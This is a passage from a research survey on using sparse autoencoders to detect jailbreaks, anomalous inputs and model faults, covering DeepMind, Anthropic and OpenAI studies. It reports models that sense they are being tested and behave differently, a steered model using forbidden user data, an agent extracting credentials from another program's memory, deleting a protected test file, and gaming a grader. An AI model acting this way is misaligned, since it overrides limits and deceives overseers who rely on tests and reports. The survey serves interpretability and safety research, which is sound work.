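Unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak works without anyone altering the model, and anyone who can talk to a chatbot can invent a new one. Developers cannot collect examples of jailbreaks that nobody has written yet, so they need detectors that still work when the prompts change. SAEs might help in two ways. A feature for harmful intent might stay active however a user disguises the request. The SAE might also behave abnormally on an unfamiliar prompt, which could be used to flag the prompt even if no feature represents what is unusual about it.

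Recognising a known concept in a new disguise is easier than what Casper asked for in his seventh item. Web text contains many examples of people who want to cause harm, so any large SAE corpus already includes the concept of harmful intent.

### Harmful intent behind a new jailbreak

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this easier task, and they had expected SAEs to do well on it. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, including directions that reflect accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it learns from. A classifier limited to a few SAE features is less able to use these differences, so it might rely on concepts that still apply when the prompts change.

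The researchers trained the classifiers to tell from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depended on the request, not the model's answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak succeeded. The training set had about 4,000 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers added one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent without changing the original words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making a prompt innocent.

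A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. A classifier with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind. On the final test, it was distinctly worse than the probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

One possible reason for the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe was the SAEs' training data. The first SAEs that Smith and colleagues used were trained on pretraining text formatted as user messages, without any of the chat model's own answers. Further training on real chat data closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data alone did about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts made no clear difference, though the measurements were noisy enough to hide a small benefit.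 Since even SAEs trained on those prompts lacked features as good as the probe's direction, missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but on the final test it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the ones tuned on chat. Some of the information that identifies a harmful request in unfamiliar conditions is therefore in the reconstruction error, which classifiers built on features cannot use.

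The researchers are unsure what explains the rest, but they suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever writes the labels. The dictionary may lack directions that matter, or it may represent accidental differences as clearly as real ones, in which case using only a few features would not protect against them.

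A feature can also be too insensitive to serve as a detector. A reader commenting on *EIS XIII* noted that some texts plainly about the danger of advanced AI only weakly activated Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for it. A detector would need a threshold close to zero to catch them.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped to clean the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two original collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, which the researchers might never have noticed with a linear probe alone. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which presumably improved the probe. Even so, this project and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring failures that nobody can explain.

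### Features that do not transfer

The comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks that Peng and colleagues reviewed suggests that DeepMind's result was not specific to jailbreaks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding an SAE would help a developer who already had five standard kinds of classifier. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test.

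With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAEs also brought no average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the number of examples, in some cases to two, or when they made one answer much rarer than the other. When they gave some of the training examples wrong labels, an SAE classifier did not beat ordinary logistic regression. Anthropic's few case studies on Sonnet had suggested that SAE features might have an advantage when examples are scarce, but this much broader test does not support that for detection.

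They also made eight tests in which the new examples differed from the training examples. Some were in another language, some changed historical figures' names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

In one of these failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". The feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active on English and completely inactive on French. The label was accurate for the texts it was based on, but the feature represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living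 room. Features can be more general than this, since Sonnet's SAE had one for the word "bridge" in several languages. But an auditor who has seen only English examples cannot tell which kind of feature they have.

The researchers also considered whether the classifiers were relying on irrelevant features. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the best. This raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in prompts, so most of the problem was in the features themselves.

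The study did find a case where a feature had an advantage. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. An SAE learns its features without labels, so it cannot learn labelling mistakes. However, logistic regression could also identify the sentences with suspect labels, and the two methods were about equally accurate over the whole dataset.

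*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also explains how earlier work could have found SAEs slightly ahead by comparing them with baselines that used less of the prompt. A classifier that uses only a prompt's last token may miss evidence earlier in the text. When the researchers gave the SAE classifier each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, it beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of the tasks they tried, up from 2.2%. When they let the baselines use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

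In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a more abstract concept, whether a question is answerable. They searched public SAEs for Gemma 2 for features that detect this, using 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage. On other questions from the same dataset, the best single features classified about 80% correctly and a linear probe about 90%. They then tried the same features and probe on four other kinds of question, including equations with a missing value and requests for the age of a person who might or might not be famous.

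Neither method transferred reliably. Several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features also did well on the questions about famous people, where the probe did badly. But the features did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining features improved the results on the original dataset but did no better than the best single feature on the others. So a linear probe is not always the safer choice, and DeepMind's result of 0.999 may be partly because harmful intent is unusually easy to detect.

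Heindrich and colleagues also found that, at an earlier layer, the SAE did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the famous people. The researchers had originally selected different features because their examples were all of one kind. They found the better ones by using labelled examples of the new kinds of question, which a developer waiting for an unknown jailbreak does not have.

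### Is the training method to blame?

These results are about existing SAEs. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) argue that better training would produce better features. The usual loss rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations with few features, whether or not those features correspond to separate concepts. If a general concept often appears with a specific one, the SAE can use fewer features by letting the specific feature cover both, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, features for "ab" and "ap" did this for some words beginning with "a".

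Their remedy is to replace about 30% of a passage's tokens with "..." before the language model reads it, and to train the SAE on the resulting activations. Concepts that usually occur together then appear separately more often. This is a sensible response to the simulations in which an SAE failed because its training data contained too few combinations of concepts, and it doesn't require anyone to know which concepts are missing.

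Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested masking on the eight shifted datasets from the sparse-probing study. The average score rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and by 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but classifiers trained on the raw activations still did better on both models. The SAEs had only 4,096 features each, and the gains came from a strict setting with about 20 features active at a time. On Gemma, masking clearly reduced absorption at this setting but slightly increased it when 80 or 160 features could be active. Masking may therefore be repairing damage caused by too strict a limit on active features.

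The results partly support the defenders, since changing only the training made features more reliable on unfamiliar text. But the improvement was small, and the SAEs already used a recent design intended to reduce absorption. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

### Raising an alarm without a concept

A detector of harmful intent does not help with dangers its makers did not think of. An SAE might still reveal that an input is unusual. Any part of the activations that lies in a direction the SAE never learned ends up in the reconstruction error. An unusual input may also activate features that are rarely active, or far more features than normal.

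Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine these signs into one number, which they call an energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature *i* is active. The logarithm is large for rare features, so they add more to the score than common ones.

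Suppose *s* is 0.5, a feature for French is active on 10% of the training examples, and a feature for harpsichords is active on 0.1%. Each unit of the French feature then adds log 9, or about 2.2, and each unit of the harpsichord feature adds log 999, or about 6.9.

| Input | Squared error | Strength of French | Strength of harpsichord | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary French sentence | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 5.4 |
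| French sentence with a secret trigger | 9 | 2 | 0 | 22.4 |
| French sentence about harpsichords | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 12.3 |

A threshold of 10 would catch the trigger even though the SAE has no feature for it, but it would also flag the harpsichords. Because the formula multiplies by a feature's strength, a harmless passage that activated the French feature at a strength of 10 would score 23, slightly more than the trigger.

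### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

Text absent from a modern language model's training data is hard to find, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contained essentially no spelling mistakes. The model had 25 million parameters and processed text one letter at a time. They trained SAEs on the same stories, then put typos into new ones. When every word had a typo, the SAE for the seventh of the model's eight layers used nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

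They compared the energy score with two older measures, entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. Entropy is a standard measure of a model's uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The table gives each measure's AUROC for distinguishing stories with typos from clean ones.

| Share of words with a typo | Energy score | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance |
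|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.573 | 0.762 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.784 | 0.982 |

The SAE was the best of the three, though the Mahalanobis distance was close behind and needs no extra network. Typos were absent from both the SAE corpus and the language model's own training data, so this is a clear case of an SAE reacting to something its corpus lacked. The reaction was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a realistic model whose training data probably included many typos. The average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words, and the scores for the two kinds of text overlapped more.

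The researchers then gave this Llama model 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Another language model judged that 4,571 succeeded and the rest failed. The researchers used an existing SAE from Goodfire, trained on a million public chatbot conversations, which probably included some attempted jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks activated more features on the last token of the prompt than failed ones did. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. A difference like this is expected, because the researchers chose those features for their correlation with success.

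A detector based on the number of extra active features told successful jailbreaks from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy, a modest improvement over the 54% from guessing "failed" every time. The test does not show whether the detector could pick out jailbreaks from a stream of ordinary requests, as a developer would want an alarm to do. The researchers say they were not trying to compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts.

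### Unusual photographs

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked with images, for which there are standard tests of this kind. They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of a model that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For each class, they recorded the average strength of every feature. When a new image arrives, the method checks which class the model has chosen and compares the image's features with the average for that class:

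$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{\mathbf{z}_l\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c,l}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_l\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c,l}\rVert}$$

Here **z**ₗ is the list of feature strengths at layer *l*, **μ** is the average list for the chosen class *c*, and *L* is the set of layers. A low score means that the image has an unusual pattern of features for the class the model assigned to it, such as "teapot". The method does not use the reconstruction error.

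The researchers tested it on eight collections of images from outside the ImageNet classes, such as textures, handwritten digits and medical scans, and compared it with seven other methods. The table gives average results for two image models and four of the methods. "Missed" is the share of unusual images that a method accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of normal ones.

| Method | AUROC, vision transformer | Missed | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Missed |
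|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| VIM | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |

The SAE method had a clear lead on the vision transformer and almost none on the older ResNet-50. Its results also varied widely with the type of image. On the vision transformer, it scored 0.986 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like ordinary photographs, but only 0.726 for new objects chosen to resemble the familiar ones. A dangerous prompt that closely resembles a harmless one is more like the second case. The method also had the best average on three further collections, which showed familiar classes in images that were corrupted, taken in unusual conditions or made in an artistic style.

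Some of the lead may come from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that using intermediate layers improved the SAE method on every collection, but improved the nearest-neighbour method even more.

### Would an ordinary autoencoder do as well?

Casper's original list included detecting unusual inputs, and he wanted an SAE to do this better than a non-sparse autoencoder, which also compresses and rebuilds activations but doesn't limit how many of its units can be active together. A non-sparse autoencoder is usually simpler to train, and detecting unusual inputs by their reconstruction error doesn't require nameable features.

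Often there is no reason to expect an SAE and an ordinary autoencoder to differ on such inputs. In the three-dimensional model with directions for French, code and a secret trigger, if the trigger is again missing from the training data, an ordinary autoencoder with two hidden units can learn to reconstruct everything made of French and code. On the French sentence with the trigger, (2, 0, 3), it leaves a squared error of 9, the same as the SAE.

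Sparsity could help detect inputs that combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the training data always contains French or code but never both, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. For the activation (2, 3, 0), it keeps the stronger feature and rebuilds (0, 3, 0), with a squared error of 4. The ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the vector exactly, so its error doesn't flag the input. However, the SAE's one-feature limit would also prevent an investigator from using the features to tell that both French and code were present.

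Neither of the 2026 studies makes Casper's comparison. Suresh and colleagues compare their score with entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. The image study comes closest by including VIM, because part of VIM's score measures how badly an activation can be rebuilt from the main directions of variation, which is what the simplest non-sparse autoencoder does. But VIM uses only the final layer and adds information from the model's class scores, so the difference between it and the SAE method cannot be attributed to sparsity. Karmacharya and colleagues also found that their method improved as they allowed more active features, until it levelled off at about 448 of the dictionary's 2,048, which is not very sparse.

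Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on the same classes in other forms, so the task was recognition rather than anomaly detection. With the image model DINOv2, SAE features raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on deliberately difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic versions. With ResNet, SAE features lowered accuracy on every test collection that differed from the training photographs.

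Olson and colleagues also trained autoencoders with the sparsity penalty set to zero and report results similar to those from the original activations. This suggests that sparsity was responsible where the SAE helped. But they mention this only briefly, and their results were mixed. To satisfy Casper, someone would have to repeat the comparison with jailbreaks or faulty models.

### Pulling features back towards normal

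Suresh and colleagues went on to use SAE features for a repair. They began with the jailbreaks that Llama had refused and averaged the strength of every SAE feature on the last token of those prompts. This average was their reference. They then trained the model so that successful jailbreaks would produce similar feature strengths:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{h}_n)-\bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{refused}}\big\rVert^2$$

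Here **f**(**h**ₙ) is the list of feature strengths on the *n*-th successful jailbreak, and the term with a bar is the reference. If a role-play feature has an average strength of 1 on refused prompts but 4 on a successful jailbreak, it adds 9 to the sum for that jailbreak.

The training left the model's original weights alone and added small adjustments to them, a technique called LoRA. For a weight matrix **W**, the model uses

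$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + c\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

where *c* is a fixed number and **B** and **A** are two thin matrices. With the thickness of four that the researchers chose, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs only about 33,000 new numbers, compared with almost 17 million in **W**. They adjusted only the attention parts of the layers before the one the SAE reads. The SAE is needed during training but not afterwards, which is an advantage over steering.

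On 1,988 prompts kept out of training, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.09%. The model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.5% before. For comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model, flagged 48.3% of the jailbreaks.

This is a strong repair, and the test for side effects is better than in most of the steering experiments. But it needed about 8,000 jailbreaks and a judgement of whether each had worked. The test prompts came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show that the repair works on a new kind of jailbreak. DeepMind's test was stricter because it held back whole jailbreaks. The method would also pull successful jailbreaks towards the refused ones even if the successful ones were not abnormal. To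 show that the SAE matters, the researchers would need to pull the raw activations towards their average on refused prompts, or fine-tune the model to refuse, and compare the results.

They used the same method on transcription errors. The model had to answer questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed imperfectly. They had the original text of every passage, and trained on 5,000 pairs of transcribed and original passages to bring the features on the transcribed versions closer to the average for the originals. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

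| Passages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy transcripts | 49.45% | 58.33% |
| Clean text | 59.97% | 67.88% |

The training raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points on the transcripts and almost eight on clean text. Accuracy on the transcripts nearly reached the original model's accuracy on clean text, but the trained model was still 9.6 points less accurate on transcripts than on clean text, compared with 10.5 before training. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with transcription errors. The training may have made the model better at the task in general, for example at giving answers in the expected form.

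### From an alarm to a fault

An alarm indicates that an input is unlike the SAE's training data, not that it is dangerous. In the small story model, clean stories had an average energy score of 527.9, stories with typos in half their words scored 568.7, and passages of Shakespeare scored 600.4. A jailbreak in plain modern English could easily score closer to normal than Shakespeare does.

An investigator could read the labels of the active features to find out what caused an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues tested this by having a language model judge whether the labels of an image's most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted less often on unusual images than on normal ones, especially in later layers, so they are least reliable on the inputs that set off the alarm. If the alarm came from the reconstruction error, there are no labels to read.

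Many faults would not raise an alarm because they appear on ordinary inputs. The model with the hidden objective added chocolate to everyday recipes, and emergent misalignment can appear when someone asks for quick ways to make money. If developers train the SAE on the faulty model's own activations, it may learn the fault as normal. They could instead use an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, but harmless changes might then also raise the reconstruction error.

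When an alarm does come from a real fault, the practical next step is to read the model's answers to the flagged prompts and look for what they have in common. The answers, rather than the detector's features, then reveal the misbehaviour, and a detector without nameable features could have flagged the same prompts.

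## Unplanned behaviours in released models

Developers also run SAEs on models they are about to release, whose faults nobody planted. Anthropic reports some of this work in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describe their SAEs similarly. Anthropic trained each SAE on a single layer of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

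These descriptions do not identify the text that supplied the activations. That text could have included the behaviours the SAE later helped to study, so none of these cases can count as recovery of an absent behaviour. They can still show whether an SAE helps with faults that no experimenter designed.

### Suspicion of being tested

During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it seemed to be in a test. It said so in more than 80% of its answers to 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and it misbehaved in none of them. Anthropic had therefore noticed these remarks before using an SAE, and wanted to know whether the model would behave equally well if it did not suspect a test.

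The researchers compared an early post-training snapshot with the finished model and ranked the SAE's features by how much their average strength had risen. On the 100 scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content had risen most. The researchers measured feature strength only on the scenario prompts, so the rise could not come from the model's own remarks about being tested. On some of the misbehaviour tests, features for fictional content, machine-generated text and online discussion of AI safety were also near the top. These features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

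They then steered the model away from ten SAE features and four directions made without the SAE. The four directions came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a statement that a scenario is fictional and a statement that it is real. Steering away from each of the 14 reduced the model's remarks about tests. Steering away from some of them also made the model misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, while steering with ten random features never did. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without any steering. On a separate test about financial crimes, none of the 14 caused misbehaviour.

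Steering away from the feature for fake content also had a large effect in longer simulated tasks. In one, the model had to train a content filter and normally refused to use real users' data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. However, the direction for fictional scenarios had similarly broad effects, so the steering did not depend on the SAE. The SAE mainly helped by suggesting what to look for. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it used only directions made from contrasting prompts.

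The evidence is weaker for the model's behaviour without steering. In the earlier snapshot, among answers that did not mention a test, the natural strength of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

This diagnosed the problem but did not fix it, because the steering made the model behave worse. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and the problem has continued in later models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 62%. Anthropic reports that remarks about testing became significantly more common again in the later Claude Sonnet 5, and that the model's internal representations largely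 distinguish tests from real use.

### Tracing bad answers to features

The features that change most during training are not always the ones that cause a behaviour. At OpenAI, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select for causes directly. Their method needs only one model, provided it sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely an answer would become if the prompt's activations contained only an average amount of the feature's direction:

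$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{h}_t-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **h**ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*, **h̄** is the average over many prompts, and **g**ₜ is the slope of the loss with respect to **h**ₜ. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability.

Suppose the activation is 2 units further along a feature's direction than average. If the slope along that direction is −0.5 for the bad answer, δ is 1, so the direction makes the bad answer more likely. If the slope is 0.1 for the good answer, δ is −0.2, so the direction makes the good answer slightly less likely. The difference is 1.2, and the feature's score is the average of such differences over tokens and pairs of answers. The formula uses the SAE's directions but not its encoder.

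Dupré la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong health advice, which is a planted fault. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They do not say how this second fault arose or whether OpenAI released the model, so it is only a possible example of an unplanned fault. They also had to know about the fault beforehand, because they selected the features using 148 pairs of appropriate and inappropriate answers.

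In both models, the 100 features with the highest scores included more that could induce or suppress the fault than the 100 features whose strength differed most from a well-behaved model. The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", scored highest in both. It is most active on long, emotional political arguments. Steering towards it increased broad misbehaviour by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40%, more than steering towards any other feature they tested. An investigator trying to explain unwanted agreement would probably have started with features for praise or politeness, so the method may have found a cause they would have missed.

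The researchers compared their method only with another way of choosing SAE features. They could have used the same pairs of answers to compute a simple average-difference direction, but they did not test one. Steering away from many of the features reduced both faults, but they did not try to make the repair permanent. They say their SAEs usually have two million features, but not what text the SAEs were trained on. The SAE in OpenAI's earlier work on emergent misalignment was the same size, but they do not say whether they used that one. Like Anthropic's cases, this one cannot count as recovery of an absent behaviour.

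### Four investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. This behaviour was easy to see but difficult to explain. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic found that an SAE feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the user had mentioned vodka.

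Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the same conversation with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose real language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations where the model switched languages, each time to a different one, the descriptions mentioned the new language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

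This led them to suspect the fine-tuning data. If some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's original language. They later found such examples. They do not report removing them and retraining the model, so the explanation is convincing but no experiment has confirmed it. Anthropic describes the switching as a problem of earlier versions.

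The SAE gave a similar but less useful clue. A feature for Russia might also be active on a question about Moscow, whereas an early version of the natural language autoencoder described the message as "likely translated from Russian". It is also unclear whether the autoencoder recovered something absent from training data. About 95% of its corpus resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from the post-training of previous Claude models. The corpus may have contained few or no malformed examples, but the autoencoder usually starts from a snapshot of a Claude model that could already have learned from such examples.

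A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is much harder to verify. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model decided not to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No training document can confirm whether the model represented the situation this way.

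Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether their measure of a model's suspicion that it was being tested rose and fell when it should. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. The measure flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic often lowered the measure and never raised it.

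The measure therefore probably tracks suspicion, but its percentages don't reliably estimate how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that only read what the model had written. The researchers recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions. SAE features added little when Anthropic monitored features for being tested during reinforcement learning. The features were active for a genuine reason in about one transcript in 1,000, and the model had usually already stated its suspicion.

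The labels of features can also suggest the wrong explanation. In a third investigation, Anthropic gave the model a rigged tool that returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie. They traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had already calculated 491 while reading the question, and that this had outweighed the tool's result. The deception features became active only after the false report, so they did not cause it, though they may show that the model had registered the discrepancy.

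The fourth investigation examined a model that repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 but then wrote 48, with growing signs of frustration. Anthropic had noticed this while reviewing training transcripts. A feature that promotes "48" was active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. Training had wrongly rewarded 48 as the correct answer, which supports the explanation that the model had memorised it. Anthropic estimates that such episodes were 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview.

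### Monitoring a model during training

In all these cases, someone had noticed the behaviour before using the SAE. Anthropic reversed the order with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. The researchers selected features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and measured them on samples of post-training transcripts. When a feature's peak strength was in the top 1%, a Claude-based system grouped the transcript with similar ones. It discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

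One of the transcripts showed a bug in the training. The model had to delete some files, but the deletion tool was missing, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found through this monitoring.

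This is the best evidence in the three cards that SAE features can draw attention to a problem nobody planned. However, the researchers had chosen most of the concepts in advance, and the emptied files were visible in the transcript. A language model reading the transcripts might have found the same episode, and Anthropic does not compare the two approaches in its account of the monitoring.

The SAE was less useful for explaining misbehaviour that staff had already seen. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering away from this feature reduced the search for credentials, and the model used ordinary methods instead. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model refused the task as unsafe. As with the features for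 reward-model errors in the Haiku audit, the researchers could not tell from the label which way to steer.

The researchers also struggled to explain why post-training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Changes in a feature's strength did not clearly match the effect of steering with that feature. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better. Searching for phrases and commands from the misbehaviour turned up examples that had directly reinforced it. The researchers believe such aggressive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, but they used steering only to study them.

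Another episode suggests a gap in the SAE's dictionary. An early version of the model was told not to modify test files but deleted one that its changes had broken. It never mentioned grading, yet natural-language descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens. SAE features for rule-breaking were active, but the researchers found none for a grader. They trust the descriptions and suspect the SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. The descriptions could still be wrong, and nobody tested whether representing a grader affected the model's behaviour.

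Later models may often be aware that they are being graded without saying so. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports this in about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks where the model had a high risk of exploiting the grader.

### Realistic faults without known answers

Anthropic could score the audits of the Haiku model because its researchers knew the hidden objective. They have no known answer to check their findings against when they audit a released model. A feature may have a plausible label and steering may have the expected effect, but another explanation could fit equally well. The researchers also cannot tell how many faults the SAE missed, so they cannot work out a success rate from a few successful cases.

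Planted faults solve this problem, but they may be too easy to find, a concern raised in both the Haiku audit and the work on narrow fine-tuning. A method that works well on planted faults could fail on one that developed gradually from many kinds of data.

The language switching and the wrong answer of 48 fall somewhere between the two. Both arose by accident, but the researchers could later check their explanations against mistakes in the training data. Unspoken suspicion has no comparable record, and may not have a single cause.

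Users' responses can be another source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which reasoning models use these responses to look for unanticipated faults in real conversations. The method does not need an SAE, but it can find a fault only after the model has reached users, and only if their responses show some sign of it.

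## What a success would show, and how to test for one

Casper's inference from a success to a generalisable understanding of the network can be written out step by step, roughly like this:

1. The behaviour was absent from the SAE corpus.
2. Investigators used the SAE to locate it, without hints about what they would find.
3. Their correction acted on the behaviour's cause.
4. The best explanation is that the SAE's dictionary captures parts of the network's computation that the network reuses in new situations.

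This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the experiment's evidence against the other explanations, of which there are at least four.

### Other explanations for a success

The corpus may have contained near-copies of the behaviour that nobody noticed. If researchers read 3,000 random documents from a corpus of a million and find no examples, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 is an example, which still allows for almost 1,000 in the corpus. If the frequency threshold from Sonnet holds, an SAE with 65,000 live features and a corpus of 500 million tokens has an even chance of learning a concept that appears about 7,700 times. At ten mentions per document, 770 overlooked documents would be enough to give the SAE that chance. A keyword search would catch exact copies but could miss paraphrases, translations and fiction.

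An apparent success may also come from the labelled examples used to select the feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any set of labelled examples, even if the SAE has learned nothing useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, the features' directions were random and only the rest of the SAE could learn. The study used labelled examples to pick the single feature that best identified a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. At one sparsity setting, the features with random directions were 70% accurate, the same as those of the fully trained SAE.

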